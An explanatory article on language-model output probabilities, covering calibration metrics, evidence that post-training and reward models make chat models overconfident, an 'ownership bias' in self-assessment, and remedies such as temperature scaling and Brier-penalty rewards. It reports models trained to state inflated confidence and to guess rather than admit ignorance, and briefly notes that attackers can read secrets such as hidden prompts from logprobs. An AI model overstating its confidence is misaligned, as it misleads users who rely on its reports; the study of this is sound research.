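# Output probabilities as a measure of model confidence: calibration, attacks and monitoring

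## What token probabilities are and what it means for them to be calibrated

A language model writes text one token at a time, where a token is a word or part of a word. At each step, the model computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary, and a sampling program picks one. Most applications show the chosen tokens and discard the probabilities. Classifiers, which are networks that sort images or documents into categories, similarly compute a probability for each category.

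If the answers to which a model gives a probability of 95% are right about 95% of the time, a developer can use the probabilities to flag invented facts or to notice inputs unlike anything in the training data. The probabilities also interest outsiders, because they depend on things the developer may want to keep private, such as the training texts, the network's weights or the instructions hidden in a prompt. Some of these uses don't need the probabilities to be accurate, and much confusion in the field comes from failing to distinguish the different ways a probability can be good.

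### From a prompt to a list of probabilities

Software first cuts the prompt into tokens. The network processes them and puts out one raw score, called a logit, for each of the $K$ tokens in its vocabulary. Logits can be of any size and either sign, so they are not yet probabilities. The softmax function converts them by exponentiating each one and dividing by the total:

$$p_i = \frac{\exp(z_i/T)}{\sum_{j=1}^{K}\exp(z_j/T)}$$

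Here $z_i$ is the logit of token $i$, and $T$ is the temperature, a positive number that the user or developer sets. At $T=1$ the logits are unchanged.

Suppose the prompt is "The capital of France is" and the only possible next tokens are Paris, Lyon and Rome, with logits 4, 2 and 1. Softmax at temperature 1 gives them probabilities of 0.84, 0.11 and 0.04. At temperature 2 the probabilities flatten to 0.63, 0.23 and 0.14, and at temperature 0.5 they sharpen to 0.98, 0.02 and 0.002. Paris remains the most likely token at all three temperatures. *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (Guo, Pleiss and colleagues, 2017) notes that as $T$ grows, the probability of each of the $K$ options approaches $1/K$, and as $T$ approaches zero, the probability of the top option approaches 1. The probabilities depend only on the differences between logits. Adding 10 to all three would not change them,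 because the extra factor cancels in the softmax.

APIs, the interfaces through which other programs query a model, usually return these probabilities as logprobs, that is, as their natural logarithms. Paris at 0.84 has a logprob of −0.17 and Rome one of −3.17; a logprob of 0 means 100%. Logarithms are convenient because the probability of a whole answer $y$ to a prompt $x$ is a product over its $n$ tokens, each one conditional on the tokens before it,

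$$p(y \mid x) = \prod_{t=1}^{n} p(y_t \mid x, y_{<t}),$$

and with logprobs the product becomes a sum. OpenAI's *Using logprobs* (2023), an archived recipe for developers, works through a case where a model names and prints a blue heart emoji in 14 tokens. None of the tokens has a probability below 89%, yet the whole answer comes to 72.19%. Long answers get small probabilities for no other reason than their length, so researchers often compare $p(y \mid x)^{1/n}$, the geometric mean per token.

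Access to logprobs depends on the provider and the model. OpenAI's current API can return them on request, along with the top alternatives at each position (*Create a model response*). But support for request parameters varies by model, particularly among newer reasoning models, which work through intermediate steps before answering (*Create chat completion*). In the forum thread *GPT 5.2 LogProbs support removed?*, a user quotes an error message that logprobs are not available for such models.

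### Entropy and perplexity

Entropy measures how widely a distribution spreads over its options:

$$H = -\sum_{i=1}^{K} p_i \ln p_i$$

In the example of the French capital, entropy is 0.52 at temperature 1 and 0.91 at temperature 2. Exponentiating these values makes them easier to interpret, because $e^H$ acts as an effective number of options, about 1.7 at temperature 1 and 2.5 at temperature 2. Four equally likely options would give exactly 4.

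Perplexity applies the same idea to the tokens of an actual text. It is the exponential of the average negative logprob:

$$\mathrm{PPL} = \exp\left(-\frac{1}{n}\sum_{t=1}^{n}\ln p(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})\right)$$

If three tokens have probabilities of 0.9, 0.5 and 0.8, the product of those probabilities is 0.36, their geometric mean is 0.71, and the perplexity is the reciprocal of that mean, 1.41. In OpenAI's recipe, an answer about whether AI had grown in the last decade has a perplexity of 1.16, and an answer about the future of AI has a perplexity of 1.23.

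Entropy measures how widely a model spreads probability over the possible next tokens, regardless of which one follows, while perplexity depends on the tokens that actually appear in the text. If a model gives "Paris" a probability of 0.98 but the text contains "Rome", entropy at that position is low and the contribution to perplexity is high. This is one reason perplexity is useful for testing whether a text is familiar to a model, and entropy for measuring how uncertain the model is about what to write.

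### Calibration

None of this yet connects a probability to being right. Calibration does. Call the probability that a model gives to its chosen answer its confidence, $\hat P$; let $\hat Y$ be that answer and $Y$ the correct one. Guo and colleagues define perfect calibration as

$$\mathbb{P}(\hat Y = Y \mid \hat P = p) = p \quad \text{for all } p \in [0,1].$$

If a model is calibrated, about 80 of every 100 predictions it makes with confidence 0.8 should be correct. Calibration is a property of a set of answers, so a single answer can't be calibrated or miscalibrated. It also depends on which questions are asked, and *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts* (Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues, 2025) includes this dependence in its formal definition. A model that is well calibrated on trivia may be poorly calibrated on contract law, and its outputs may not reveal the difference.

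Nobody can check the definition directly, because confidence is continuous and few answers share exactly the same value. The usual workaround is to sort answers into $M$ bins by confidence, such as 0 to 0.1 and 0.1 to 0.2, and compare each bin's average confidence with the share of its answers that are right. A reliability diagram plots each bin's accuracy against its confidence. Perfect calibration puts the points on the diagonal; points below it indicate overconfidence and points above it underconfidence. The plot does not show how many answers each bin holds, so a bin that looks badly calibrated may contain only a few.

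The expected calibration error (ECE) condenses the diagram into one number, weighting each bin $B_m$ by its share of the $N$ answers:

$$\mathrm{ECE} = \sum_{m=1}^{M} \frac{|B_m|}{N}\,\bigl|\mathrm{acc}(B_m) - \mathrm{conf}(B_m)\bigr|$$

Guo and colleagues found that a 110-layer image classifier had an ECE of 16.5% on CIFAR-100, a standard set of small pictures in 100 classes, while LeNet, a small network of a much older design, had 4.9%. They then reduced the large network's ECE to 1.3% with temperature scaling, which divides all logits by a single temperature fitted on held-out examples. Accuracy did not change, because dividing all logits by the same positive number leaves the top class the same. Their finding that modern networks are overconfident was true of the networks of 2017, but it does not hold for all networks. The literature review in *VOLTA* (2026) points to later vision architectures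 that combine high accuracy with good calibration.

One weakness of ECE is that its value depends on the choice of bins, and Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense (2026) complain in *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* that researchers rarely justify theirs. *Evaluating Persistent Calibration under Evolving Model Knowledge* (2026) uses a variant, SmoothECE, that replaces bins with smoothing. Another weakness is that ECE is an average, and *Beyond ECE* (2026) proves that it can stay close to zero even when one or a few confident errors carry unlimited risk, by the paper's own measure of risk.

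Papers also differ in which answers they include when calculating ECE. Guo and colleagues score only the top answer. *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense, 2026) scores the probabilities of all four options in a multiple-choice test, so its figures are not directly comparable with the older ones. Its own figures can be compared with each other, and they show that a more accurate model can be worse calibrated. The base version of Qwen3 4B, an open model, was trained only to predict text. It got 67.7% of the questions right with an ECE of 0.04, while the chat version got 73.0% right with an ECE of 0.24.

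An alternative measure, the Brier score, needs no bins. It is the mean squared difference between confidence $\hat p_i$ and outcome $y_i$, with $y_i$ equal to 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one:

$$\mathrm{BS} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}(\hat p_i - y_i)^2$$

The Brier score, for which lower is better, is a proper scoring rule, meaning its expected value is lowest when the stated probability equals the true one. The score depends on more than calibration. *EpiCaR* (2026) notes that it breaks down into calibration, resolution (how far accuracy differs between answers with different confidence) and uncertainty (how unpredictable the outcomes are overall).

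Anyone who wants these figures for a current commercial model will probably have to measure them. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense checked the public reports on nine recent model families, including GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.5 Flash, and found no calibration results in any of them. They present this as an illustration, not a full survey.

### Calibration is not discrimination

A confidence score can also be judged by whether right answers get higher values than wrong ones, whatever those values are. Researchers call this discrimination and measure it with the AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. *What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say* (2026) explains the AUROC as how often you would win a bet that a randomly drawn right answer has higher confidence than a randomly drawn wrong one. A value of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is a perfect ranking.

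AUROC stands for the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. *Fact-Checking with Large Language Models via Probabilistic Certainty and Consistency* (2026) describes drawing this curve by computing the shares of right and wrong answers that score above each possible threshold, then plotting the first against the second. The area under the curve equals the probability that a randomly chosen right answer scores higher than a randomly chosen wrong one.

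To illustrate the difference, suppose two models each answer 1,000 questions and get 700 right. Model A gives every answer a confidence of 0.70. Model B gives 0.99 to each right answer and 0.95 to each wrong one.

| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Confidence in the 700 right answers | 0.70 | 0.99 |
| Confidence in the 300 wrong answers | 0.70 | 0.95 |
| ECE (ten equal bins) | 0 | 0.278 |
| Brier score | 0.210 | 0.271 |
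| AUROC | 0.5 | 1 |

All of Model A's answers fall into one bin, with average confidence 0.70 and accuracy 0.70, so the calibration gap is zero. There are 700 × 300 = 210,000 pairs of a right and a wrong answer, and every pair is tied. Ties count half, so the AUROC is 0.5. Some papers, including *Let the Model Distribute Its Doubt* (2025), print the formula with a strict "greater than" and no rule for ties, which taken literally would give Model A an AUROC of 0. *Towards Reliable Truth-Aligned Uncertainty Estimation in Large Language Models* (2026) describes the combination of a zero gap and an AUROC of 0.5 as a degenerate case, perfectly calibrated and uninformative.

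Model B's answers also share a bin, the one from 0.9 to 1. Their average confidence is 0.7 × 0.99 + 0.3 × 0.95 = 0.978 and their accuracy is 0.70, so the ECE is the difference, 0.278. With twenty bins, 0.95 and 0.99 fall into separate bins, and the ECE rises to 0.292 for the same answers. The correct answer has the higher confidence in all 210,000 pairs, so the AUROC is 1.

Model A has the better Brier score, 0.21 against Model B's 0.271. Uncertainty is 0.7 × 0.3 = 0.21 for both models. Model A has no calibration error and no resolution, so its Brier score equals the uncertainty. Model B has the largest possible resolution, 0.21, which cancels the uncertainty and leaves only its calibration error of 0.271. A simple rule that turns 0.99 into 1 and 0.95 into 0 would remove that error and bring Model B's ECE and Brier score to zero. No such rule can lower Model A's Brier score, because its scores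 don't separate right answers from wrong ones.

Rescaling of this kind does not change the AUROC if it preserves the order of the scores. Papers often cite temperature scaling as an example. It preserves the order exactly when each question has two options, but only roughly when there are many, because the effect of the temperature depends on all the logits and not just the top one. For example, one question might have two options at 0.50 each, and another might have a top option at 0.49 and 51 others at 0.01 each. A temperature of 0.5 leaves the first question's confidence at 0.50 and raises the second's to 0.98, which reverses their order.

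Which property matters depends on the task, and using a fixed threshold with a known error rate requires calibration. Suppose a company sends out answers without review whenever confidence is at least 0.9, expecting no more than one in ten to be wrong. Model B would send out all 1,000 answers, and 300 would be wrong. Model A would send out nothing, which is correct because no part of its output meets the standard.

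A detector that only has to rank answers so that a reviewer sees the most doubtful first needs discrimination. Model B is ideal for this, while Model A is no better than random order. *How Uncertainty Estimation Scales with Sampling in Reasoning Models* (2026) uses AUROC because the confidence figures that models state in words are often on the wrong scale but still rank answers usefully. But turning a ranking into a yes-or-no decision requires a cut-off (for Model B, anywhere between 0.95 and 0.99), which has to be found on examples with known answers and may not work for other questions.

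An attacker may not need the probabilities to be calibrated or to rank right answers above wrong ones. The probabilities only have to vary with the secret, and the API has to return enough digits to show the variation. For example, a token might have probability 0.01203 under one hidden prompt and 0.01207 under another. Rounding all probabilities to two decimals would remove this difference while barely affecting calibration, since each confidence would move by at most 0.005.

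### The probability of a token and the probability of a claim

A multiple-choice answer is a single token (A, B, C or D) with a single probability, which is why so much research on calibration uses multiple-choice questions. Free text is harder because a model can word the same answer in several ways. In an example from Nakkiran and colleagues, a model asked for the capital of France might write "Paris", "It's Paris" or "The capital of France is Paris". Softmax splits the probability among these strings. If they have probabilities of 0.50, 0.25 and 0.15, and "Lyon" has the remaining 0.10, the model gives Paris a total probability of 0.90, though no single string has more than 0.50.

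The remedy in principle is to add up all strings $z$ that share a meaning. With $B$ as a function that assigns each string to a class of meanings $k$,

$$P(k \mid x) = \sum_{z\,:\,B(z)=k} p(z \mid x).$$

Researchers can't list every possible string, so they sample several answers and count how many fall into each class. Semantic entropy, a method for detecting hallucinations, starts with the same grouping.

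*Surface Form Competition* (Holtzman, West et al., 2021) showed that splitting probability among wordings of the same answer can change which answer ranks first. Asked for the most populous nation in North America, GPT-3 gave "USA" a higher probability than "Canada". With "U.S. of A." in place of "USA", "Canada" had the higher probability, because it is a much more common string. To avoid penalizing rare wordings, the paper divides an answer's probability given the question by its probability given only a generic lead-in, such as "the answer is:". With the largest GPT-3, this raised accuracy on CommonsenseQA, a test of everyday knowledge, from 61.0% to 66.7%, but lowered it on an easy set of school science questions from 73.5% to 63.3%.

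Competition from strings outside the listed choices doesn't always change the model's prediction. According to *Increasing Probability Mass on Answer Choices Does Not Always Improve Accuracy* (2023), it can't do so if the total probability of those strings is smaller than the gap between the top two choices. For example, if the top two choices have probabilities of 0.5 and 0.3 and all unlisted strings together have 0.1, adding the whole 0.1 to the second choice would raise it only to 0.4. The prediction would stay the same, but the 0.5 may still understate the total probability the model gives that answer across its different wordings.

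A true statement can also have a tiny probability because there are many other true things to write. In *From Token Probabilities to Semantic Constraints*, Richardson, Anderson and colleagues (2026) gave a small open model the words "A computer is not an" and measured the probability that the next token was "airplane". It was only 0.0055, although the sentence would be true. Entropy over the plausible continuations was 3.97, equivalent to about 53 equally likely options, so each could have only a small share of the probability. After "A computer is an", the probability of the same token was 0.00003. The difference between the two contexts, a factor of nearly 170, is informative, but either probability alone is almost no evidence of whether the sentence is true.

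Likely wording can also carry a false claim. Holtzman and colleagues observe that language models capture what people are likely to write, which is not the same as what is true. For example, a model can give "brain" a high probability after "Humans use only ten percent of their", which accurately predicts the text even though the sentence is false. Low probability is just as ambiguous, since it may reflect ignorance or a question with several good answers. Researchers therefore have to test whether a model's probabilities match the truth, using questions whose answers they already know. Even a perfectly calibrated model will be wrong in about one of every ten answers it gives at 90%.

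## Why base models are calibrated and chat models are overconfident

Base models tend to do well on tests of calibration, which measure whether a model's answers are right as often as its probabilities imply. Developers train these models only to predict text, and that training includes no check of calibration. The chat models that developers make from base models answer more questions correctly but are usually overconfident.

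Researchers observed this pattern before they could explain it. In 2017, Guo and colleagues reported overconfidence in image classifiers. Saurav Kadavath and colleagues then found in *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know* (2022) that large language models were well calibrated on multiple-choice questions, and that larger models were better calibrated. OpenAI's technical report on GPT-4 (2023) found that the model was less well calibrated after post-training than before. More recent work tries to explain the difference by examining what each kind of training optimizes.

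### Log loss is lowest at the true frequency

In pretraining, the model gives a probability to the token that actually comes next in a text, and the penalty is the negative logarithm of that probability. This penalty is the log loss, or cross-entropy. Suppose that in some large set of contexts a certain token comes next with frequency $r$, and the model always gives it probability $q$. If all other tokens count as a single alternative, the average loss is

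$$L(q) = -r\ln q - (1-r)\ln(1-q).$$

The slope of the expected log loss, $-r/q + (1-r)/(1-q)$, is zero only at $q=r$. The curve bends upward everywhere, so that point is the minimum. Log loss is therefore a proper scoring rule, like the Brier score.

If an outcome's true frequency is 0.6, assigning it a probability of 0.6 gives an average log loss of 0.673 nats (the unit of log loss when the logarithm is natural), and assigning 0.7 gives 0.696. Training can remove this difference of about 0.023 nats without teaching the model anything new about the text, because the model only has to assign 0.6 wherever it now assigns 0.7. Larger errors increase the loss far more, and assigning 0.99 adds 1.18 nats.

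The same holds when there are many possible tokens. Ravanbakhsh, Nitchi and Ngo (2026), in *Scaling Laws of Ensemble Uncertainty in Language Models*, split the expected loss into two parts,

$$L(q) = \mathbb{E}\,H(p) + \mathbb{E}\,\mathrm{KL}(p\,\|\,q),$$

where $p$ is the true distribution of the next token and $q$ is the model's. The first part is the entropy of the text itself, which no model can reduce. The second is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, the extra loss from using $q$ when the truth is $p$, and it is zero only when the two are equal. Some of that extra loss comes from miscalibration and the rest from information in the context that the model fails to use. To see how much was miscalibration, Ravanbakhsh and colleagues recalibrated the predictions of 45 public models, including several from the Qwen family. The gain was less than 0.34% of the original loss, so training had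 left very little miscalibration to remove.

Ravanbakhsh and colleagues point out that even a predictor that ignores context and assigns each token a probability equal to its overall frequency in the language would be perfectly calibrated.

### From calibrated tokens to calibrated answers

Log loss explains why a base model's probability for the letter B in a multiple-choice test is usually about right, but it doesn't obviously explain calibration on free-text answers. There, the probability of an answer is spread over many wordings, and the loss has no term for meaning. Nakkiran and colleagues propose a mechanism by which calibration over meanings could still emerge.

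They use the function $B$, introduced earlier, to assign every string to a class of answers with the same meaning. For each question, they define the model's confidence as the total probability of its most likely class, and they count its prediction as right if that class contains the correct answer.

Suppose that on questions where the largest class has 70% of the probability, it is right only 60% of the time. An easy adjustment on those questions would then lower the model's loss. It multiplies the probability of every string in the largest class by 0.643, then rescales all probabilities to sum to 1. The class falls from 0.70 to 0.45 and the other strings keep their 0.30, so after rescaling the class has 0.45/0.75 = 0.60. This reduces the loss by 0.023 nats per question, the same as in the example above.

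Nakkiran and colleagues generalize this to a family of adjustments that multiply the largest class's probability by a factor $e^{\tau}$, where $\tau$ may depend on the model's confidence. They prove that a model is perfectly calibrated over the classes exactly when no adjustment in the family lowers its loss. This is because, as $\tau$ increases from zero, the loss initially changes at a rate equal to confidence minus accuracy. In the example this rate is 0.70 − 0.60 = 0.10, so lowering the confidence reduces the loss. If the rate is zero at every level of confidence, the model is calibrated, and because the loss is convex, larger adjustments can't lower it either.

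They also prove a version for models that are only roughly calibrated. For log loss, it implies that a model with calibration error $\varepsilon$ could reduce its loss by at least $2\varepsilon^2$ nats, which is 0.02 nats for an error of 0.1. For an error of 0.01, the guaranteed reduction is only 0.0002 nats, so training provides a much weaker incentive to correct small errors than large ones.

This equivalence holds for any model and any way of grouping answers, but it doesn't show whether training will find the improvement. For that, the paper adopts an assumption from earlier work by Błasiok and colleagues that pretraining leaves no improvement the model could easily learn. The assumption is plausible because it doesn't require the model to be optimal overall. Błasiok and colleagues also proved that if small networks can represent a set of adjustments, then minimizing the loss over slightly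 larger networks yields a network that those adjustments can barely improve. This result supports the assumption but doesn't prove it for large language models.

The remaining question is when such an adjustment is easy to learn. A language model writes one token at a time, so to make "Paris" less likely as an answer it has to change the probability of its first token, before the answer exists. Nakkiran and colleagues show that the adjusted probability of the next token $y_t$ is proportional to

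$$p(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})\,\bigl[1 + (e^{\tau}-1)\,g_t\bigr],$$

where $g_t$ is the probability that the answer will end up in the largest class if $y_t$ comes next. In the example, $e^{\tau}$ is 0.643. If the first token is "Paris", the answer is certain to be in the Paris class, so $g_t$ is 1 and the factor is 0.643. For "Lyon", $g_t$ is 0 and the factor is 1. For a neutral opening such as "The", which leads to Paris 70% of the time, the factor is 0.75, and after rescaling its probability doesn't change at all.

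The calculation is simple for a model that has the values of $g_t$, and the paper proves that a small circuit on top of the model could do it. The adjustment is therefore easy to represent, though training might not learn it.

The paper's main claim, presented as a heuristic, is that a base model should be calibrated over meanings if it can easily learn to predict the distribution of its own answers from the question alone. The model doesn't need to know which answer is right, so researchers can check this condition without an answer key, which makes the claim unusually easy to test. The questions must resemble the training data, so Nakkiran and colleagues would not expect calibration on TruthfulQA, a set of questions about common misconceptions.

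### Testing the theory

The theory predicts that base models should be calibrated when they answer directly. It also predicts that either post-training or chain-of-thought reasoning, in which a model writes intermediate steps before its answer, can break calibration.

To test these predictions, Nakkiran and colleagues ran more than 650 evaluations on models with 0.5 to 72 billion parameters, mostly from the Qwen, Gemma, Mistral and Llama families. They used two sets of maths problems (GSM8K, at school level, and OpenMathInstruct-2, mostly at competition level) and two of factual questions (TriviaQA and the harder SimpleQA). For each question they sampled 50 answers at temperature 1, grouped them by meaning and took the largest group's share of the answers as the model's confidence. They prompted the models to answer in a word or phrase, in a full sentence or, for maths only, with chain-of-thought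 reasoning.

Nearly all the base models were well calibrated when they answered directly. The Qwen3 base models with 4, 8 and 14 billion parameters had a SmoothECE calibration error between 0.017 and 0.031 on OpenMathInstruct-2. Calibration was similar whether the models answered in a phrase or a sentence. Models with under a billion parameters were calibrated about as well as large ones. Kadavath and colleagues had found an effect of size, but they used multiple-choice questions and token probabilities.

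Many of the chat models were miscalibrated, and most of these were overconfident. The chat versions of the same three Qwen3 models had errors from 0.10 to 0.95, depending on the style of answer. The theory allows for this miscalibration but doesn't require it. The proof of the equivalence depends on log loss, so once developers train a model on a different objective, there is no longer a reason to expect calibration.

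A comparison of three models descended from Mistral 7B is more informative because it separates two kinds of post-training. The first was the base model. The second had gone through supervised fine-tuning, which uses log loss to teach a model to imitate example conversations. The third had also gone through direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains on pairs of answers to make the preferred one more likely than the rejected one. The DPO model was clearly the worst calibrated. This suggests that the change of objective harms calibration, rather than training on conversations, but the evidence comes from one family of models. According to Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues, a 2023 study by Chiwei Zhu and colleagues identified instruction tuning and synthetic training data as main causes of miscalibration, which is hard to reconcile with supervised fine-tuning being harmless.

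Base models also became poorly calibrated when they used chain-of-thought reasoning. With it, the same three Qwen3 base models had calibration errors of 0.20 to 0.23 on OpenMathInstruct-2. This follows from the theory, because a model that has to work out a hard problem can't predict its answer before it starts.

The base models that reasoned were underconfident. On GSM8K, the most common of the 50 sampled answers was almost always right, but it often had only a modest lead. If the right answer makes up 60% of the samples on nearly every question, for example, confidence is 0.6 and accuracy is close to 1. Chat models that reasoned were underconfident on GSM8K and overconfident on OpenMathInstruct-2.

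Nakkiran and colleagues also tested the condition itself. For Qwen2.5 base models of five sizes, they trained a LoRA adapter (a small add-on that leaves the original weights frozen) to predict the distribution of the model's own final answers on GSM8K from the question alone. Where the adapter predicted well, the original model was usually well calibrated. The adapter predicted badly, and the original model was poorly calibrated, for chain-of-thought answers and for the smallest model's answers in sentences. This is a correlation over 15 combinations of model and answer style, but it is the most direct evidence for the mechanism.

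The theory also offers a reason why the image classifiers of 2017 were overconfident even though they too were trained with log loss. People who train classifiers care about the error rate and often continue after the loss on held-out data has started to rise, whereas people who train language models watch that loss and stop before it rises.

### What the chat template adds

Chat models differ from base models in their input format as well as their training. A chat template wraps each message in markers that show whether the user or the assistant is speaking. Earlier calibration studies had tested chat models only with a template, so the template itself might have caused their overconfidence.

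Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues separated the two effects. They tested the base and instruction-tuned (chat) versions of six open models on MMLU, a multiple-choice test covering 57 subjects. They ran the tuned versions twice, once with the chat template and once with the plain prompt they gave the base models. The table gives the ECE over the probabilities of all four options.

| Model | Base | Tuned, plain prompt | Tuned, chat template |
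|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.07 | 0.12 | 0.17 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 0.06 | 0.08 | 0.11 |
| Qwen3 4B | 0.04 | 0.24 | 0.24 |
| Qwen3 30B | 0.04 | 0.11 | 0.14 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 0.06 | 0.38 | 0.42 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 0.10 | 0.22 | 0.25 |

Tuning raised accuracy in all six cases, by 3.7 percentage points on average, and raised the ECE by 0.131. The template added another 1.1 points of accuracy and 0.027 of ECE. Most of the increase in ECE therefore comes from the training, as Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues conclude, but the template's share varies a lot between models. The template made almost no difference for Qwen3 4B but accounted for about half of the increase for the two Llama models. The total increase also varied. Gemma 3 4B ended up with nearly four times the ECE of Llama 3.1 70B, although the two base models were about equally well calibrated.

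### Asking the model how sure it is

Another way to get a confidence score is P(True), a method from Kadavath and colleagues in which the model is asked whether a proposed answer to a question is correct. The score is the probability that the model gives to the token "true". This avoids the problem that the same answer can be worded in many ways, because the judgement is a single token however long the answer is.

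Stated confidence, or verbalized confidence, is a percentage or a phrase such as "somewhat high" that the model writes. Researchers convert phrases to numbers and use the result as the score instead of token probabilities, so the method works with APIs that return only text. A 2023 study by Katherine Tian and colleagues found that chat models' stated confidence was better calibrated than their token probabilities, but other studies have found that it is overconfident too.

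Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues tested all three methods on the same six models. They inserted each of the four options as the answer, one at a time, so a good score would be high for one option and low for the other three. They also varied who appeared to have given the answer by placing it in either the model's turn or the user's. The table shows the average ECE over the six models.

| | P(True) | Percentage | Phrase |
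|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 0.10 | 0.39 | 0.34 |
| Chat model, answer in its own turn | 0.29 | 0.61 | 0.50 |
| Chat model, answer in the user's turn | 0.19 | 0.43 | 0.24 |

The base models were better calibrated than the chat models used in the normal way, with every method of eliciting the score. But the confidence percentages they stated were still poorly calibrated, with an ECE of 0.39. This is consistent with the theory above, which covers only the probabilities with which a model gives different answers. Nakkiran and colleagues don't extend it to percentages that the model writes as text.

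The errors are large partly because the chat models gave high scores to several options at once. Since only one option can be right, the scores for a question's four options should add up to 100%. When the answer appeared in the model's own turn, they added up to between 198% and 315%, depending on the method. A total of 300% means the model's average confidence in each option is 75%, when only one option in four is right.

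Moving the same answer from the model's turn to the user's turn lowered average confidence by 16 percentage points when measured with P(True), 18 with percentages and 27 with phrases. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues call this an ownership bias. Sycophancy, the tendency of chat models to agree with their users, would have raised confidence in the user's answers instead. They interpret the bias as the model treating an answer in its own turn as one it had good reason to write. In most of these tests, the experimenters had inserted the answers themselves, using every option, including the wrong ones.

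The bias varies more than the averages suggest. For example, it made little difference to the calibration of Llama 3.1 70B's stated confidence or Qwen3 4B's P(True) scores. The prompts for stated confidence also asked about "your answer" in one condition and "the answer" in the other, so this difference in wording might explain some of the effect. But the same pattern appeared on GSM8K, TruthfulQA and a version of MMLU without listed options, and in GPT-5.2, where average confidence was 8 to 22 points higher for answers in the model's own turn.

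This suggests reducing a chat model's overconfidence by presenting its answer as if the user had proposed it, then asking how likely it is to be right. The method requires a second query but no training or access to the model's weights. It closed about half of the calibration gap between chat and base models with P(True), and about four-fifths with percentages. With phrases, chat models became better calibrated than base models.

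### Why post-training makes models overconfident

Most post-training after the fine-tuning stage rewards whole answers. The difference from log loss shows up in a simple case. Suppose a question has two candidate answers, and as far as the model can tell, A is right with probability 0.6 and B with probability 0.4. If the reward is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, a model that writes A with probability $q$ earns on average

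$$0.6\,q + 0.4\,(1-q) = 0.4 + 0.2\,q.$$

This is highest at $q=1$, so training on this reward pushes the model towards always writing A, with 100% confidence in an answer that is right 60% of the time. Log loss would instead be lowest at $q=0.6$, which matches how often A is right.

The same thing can happen when the reward comes from human preferences. Jiancong Xiao and colleagues (2025), cited by Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues, call this preference collapse. Optimizing for what people prefer concentrates probability on one answer, at the expense of alternatives that may also be correct. If six in ten raters prefer A, the model may end up writing A every time.

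The reward can also favour confident wording directly. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), developers train a reward model to predict which of two answers people would prefer, then train the language model to produce answers that the reward model scores highly. *Taming Overconfidence in LLMs* (Leng, Huang and colleagues, 2024) tested whether stated confidence affects these scores. The researchers added a random confidence score to two copies of each answer, from 7 to 10 on one copy and from 0 to 3 on the other. The reward models consistently scored the more confident copy higher, even when people had rejected the answer.

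They also compared two chat models on CommonsenseQA with versions of the same models from before preference training. The earlier versions gave a range of confidence scores, while the chat models gave mostly high ones. The experiment with identical answers shows a bias in the reward models, and this comparison shows that overconfidence appears after preference training. Together, the results are good evidence that the bias contributes to overconfidence, but they don't show how much of it the bias causes. The bias also can't fully explain the MMLU results, because researchers there read the probabilities of single letters and didn't ask the models to state their confidence.

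Benchmarks also encourage overconfidence. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense cite an argument by Adam Kalai and colleagues (2025) that most tests give "I don't know" the same score as a wrong answer, zero. A guess with a 10% chance of being right scores 0.1 on average, so training for high scores will produce a model that guesses rather than admits it doesn't know.

### Remedies

Temperature scaling can correct overconfidence after training. Suppose a chat model assigns a probability of 0.9 to one of two options on questions it gets right 70% of the time. Dividing its logits by a temperature of 2.6 lowers the 0.9 to 0.7. The developer finds the right temperature by minimizing log loss on questions with known answers. Log loss is a proper scoring rule, the kind of objective that the model's training had stopped using.

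The method needs the logits, or at least logprobs for all the options. A single temperature also cannot raise confidence on one dataset and lower it on another. Chat models that reason were underconfident on GSM8K and overconfident on OpenMathInstruct-2, so a temperature that improved calibration on one would probably worsen it on the other.

The alternative is to change the reward. Leng and colleagues tried two ways of doing this. In one, they retrained the reward model to prefer high confidence on answers that people had chosen and low confidence on answers that people had rejected. In the other, they left the reward model alone and adjusted its scores using

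$$r = \hat r + 2\,(\hat r - \bar r)\,(s - 0.5),$$

where $\hat r$ is the reward for the answer without its confidence statement, $\bar r$ is a running average of recent rewards and $s$ is the stated confidence on a scale from 0 to 1. If the average is 2, an answer worth 3 earns 3.8 when the model states 90% confidence, and an answer worth 1 earns only 0.2.

Both methods lowered the ECE compared with ordinary RLHF and kept accuracy about the same or better. For example, the retrained reward model reduced the ECE of Llama 3 8B on GSM8K by 6.4 percentage points and raised accuracy by 2.7 points. Neither method needs an answer key, but both therefore train the model's confidence to follow the reward model's score for an answer, which may be wrong. Another weakness is that the adjusted score is linear in $s$, so the model always scores highest by stating a confidence of either 0 or 1.

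A proper scoring rule doesn't have this weakness. Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, trained a model to write an answer followed by a confidence $q$, with the reward

$$R = c - (q - c)^2,$$

where $c$ is 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. The first term rewards correctness and the second is a Brier penalty. For an answer with probability $p$ of being right, the expected reward is highest at $q=p$, where it equals $p - p(1-p) = p^2$. Since $p^2$ rises with $p$, the model also does best by choosing the answer most likely to be right.

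Log loss lacks this second property. If the penalty were log loss, a model could give an answer that is certain to be wrong, state a confidence of 0 and receive a total of 0. An answer with a 50% chance of being right, stated honestly at 50%, would receive 0.5 − 0.69 = −0.19. Any answer with less than about a 65% chance of being right would score lower than the answer that is certain to be wrong. Damani and colleagues show that scoring rules with bounded penalties avoid this problem if the reward for correctness is large enough.

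They trained Qwen2.5-7B on a version of HotpotQA, a set of questions that require combining facts from several paragraphs. They had removed some of the relevant paragraphs, so many questions were hard or impossible to answer from the text. The last column of the table is an average over six other datasets.

| | Accuracy | AUROC | ECE | ECE on other datasets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model, stated confidence | 39.7% | 0.54 | 0.53 | 0.40 |
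| Trained on correctness only, stated confidence | 63.0% | 0.50 | 0.37 | 0.46 |
| Same model, probability of answer tokens | 63.0% | 0.72 | 0.36 | 0.42 |
| Trained with the Brier penalty, stated confidence | 62.1% | 0.69 | 0.03 | 0.21 |

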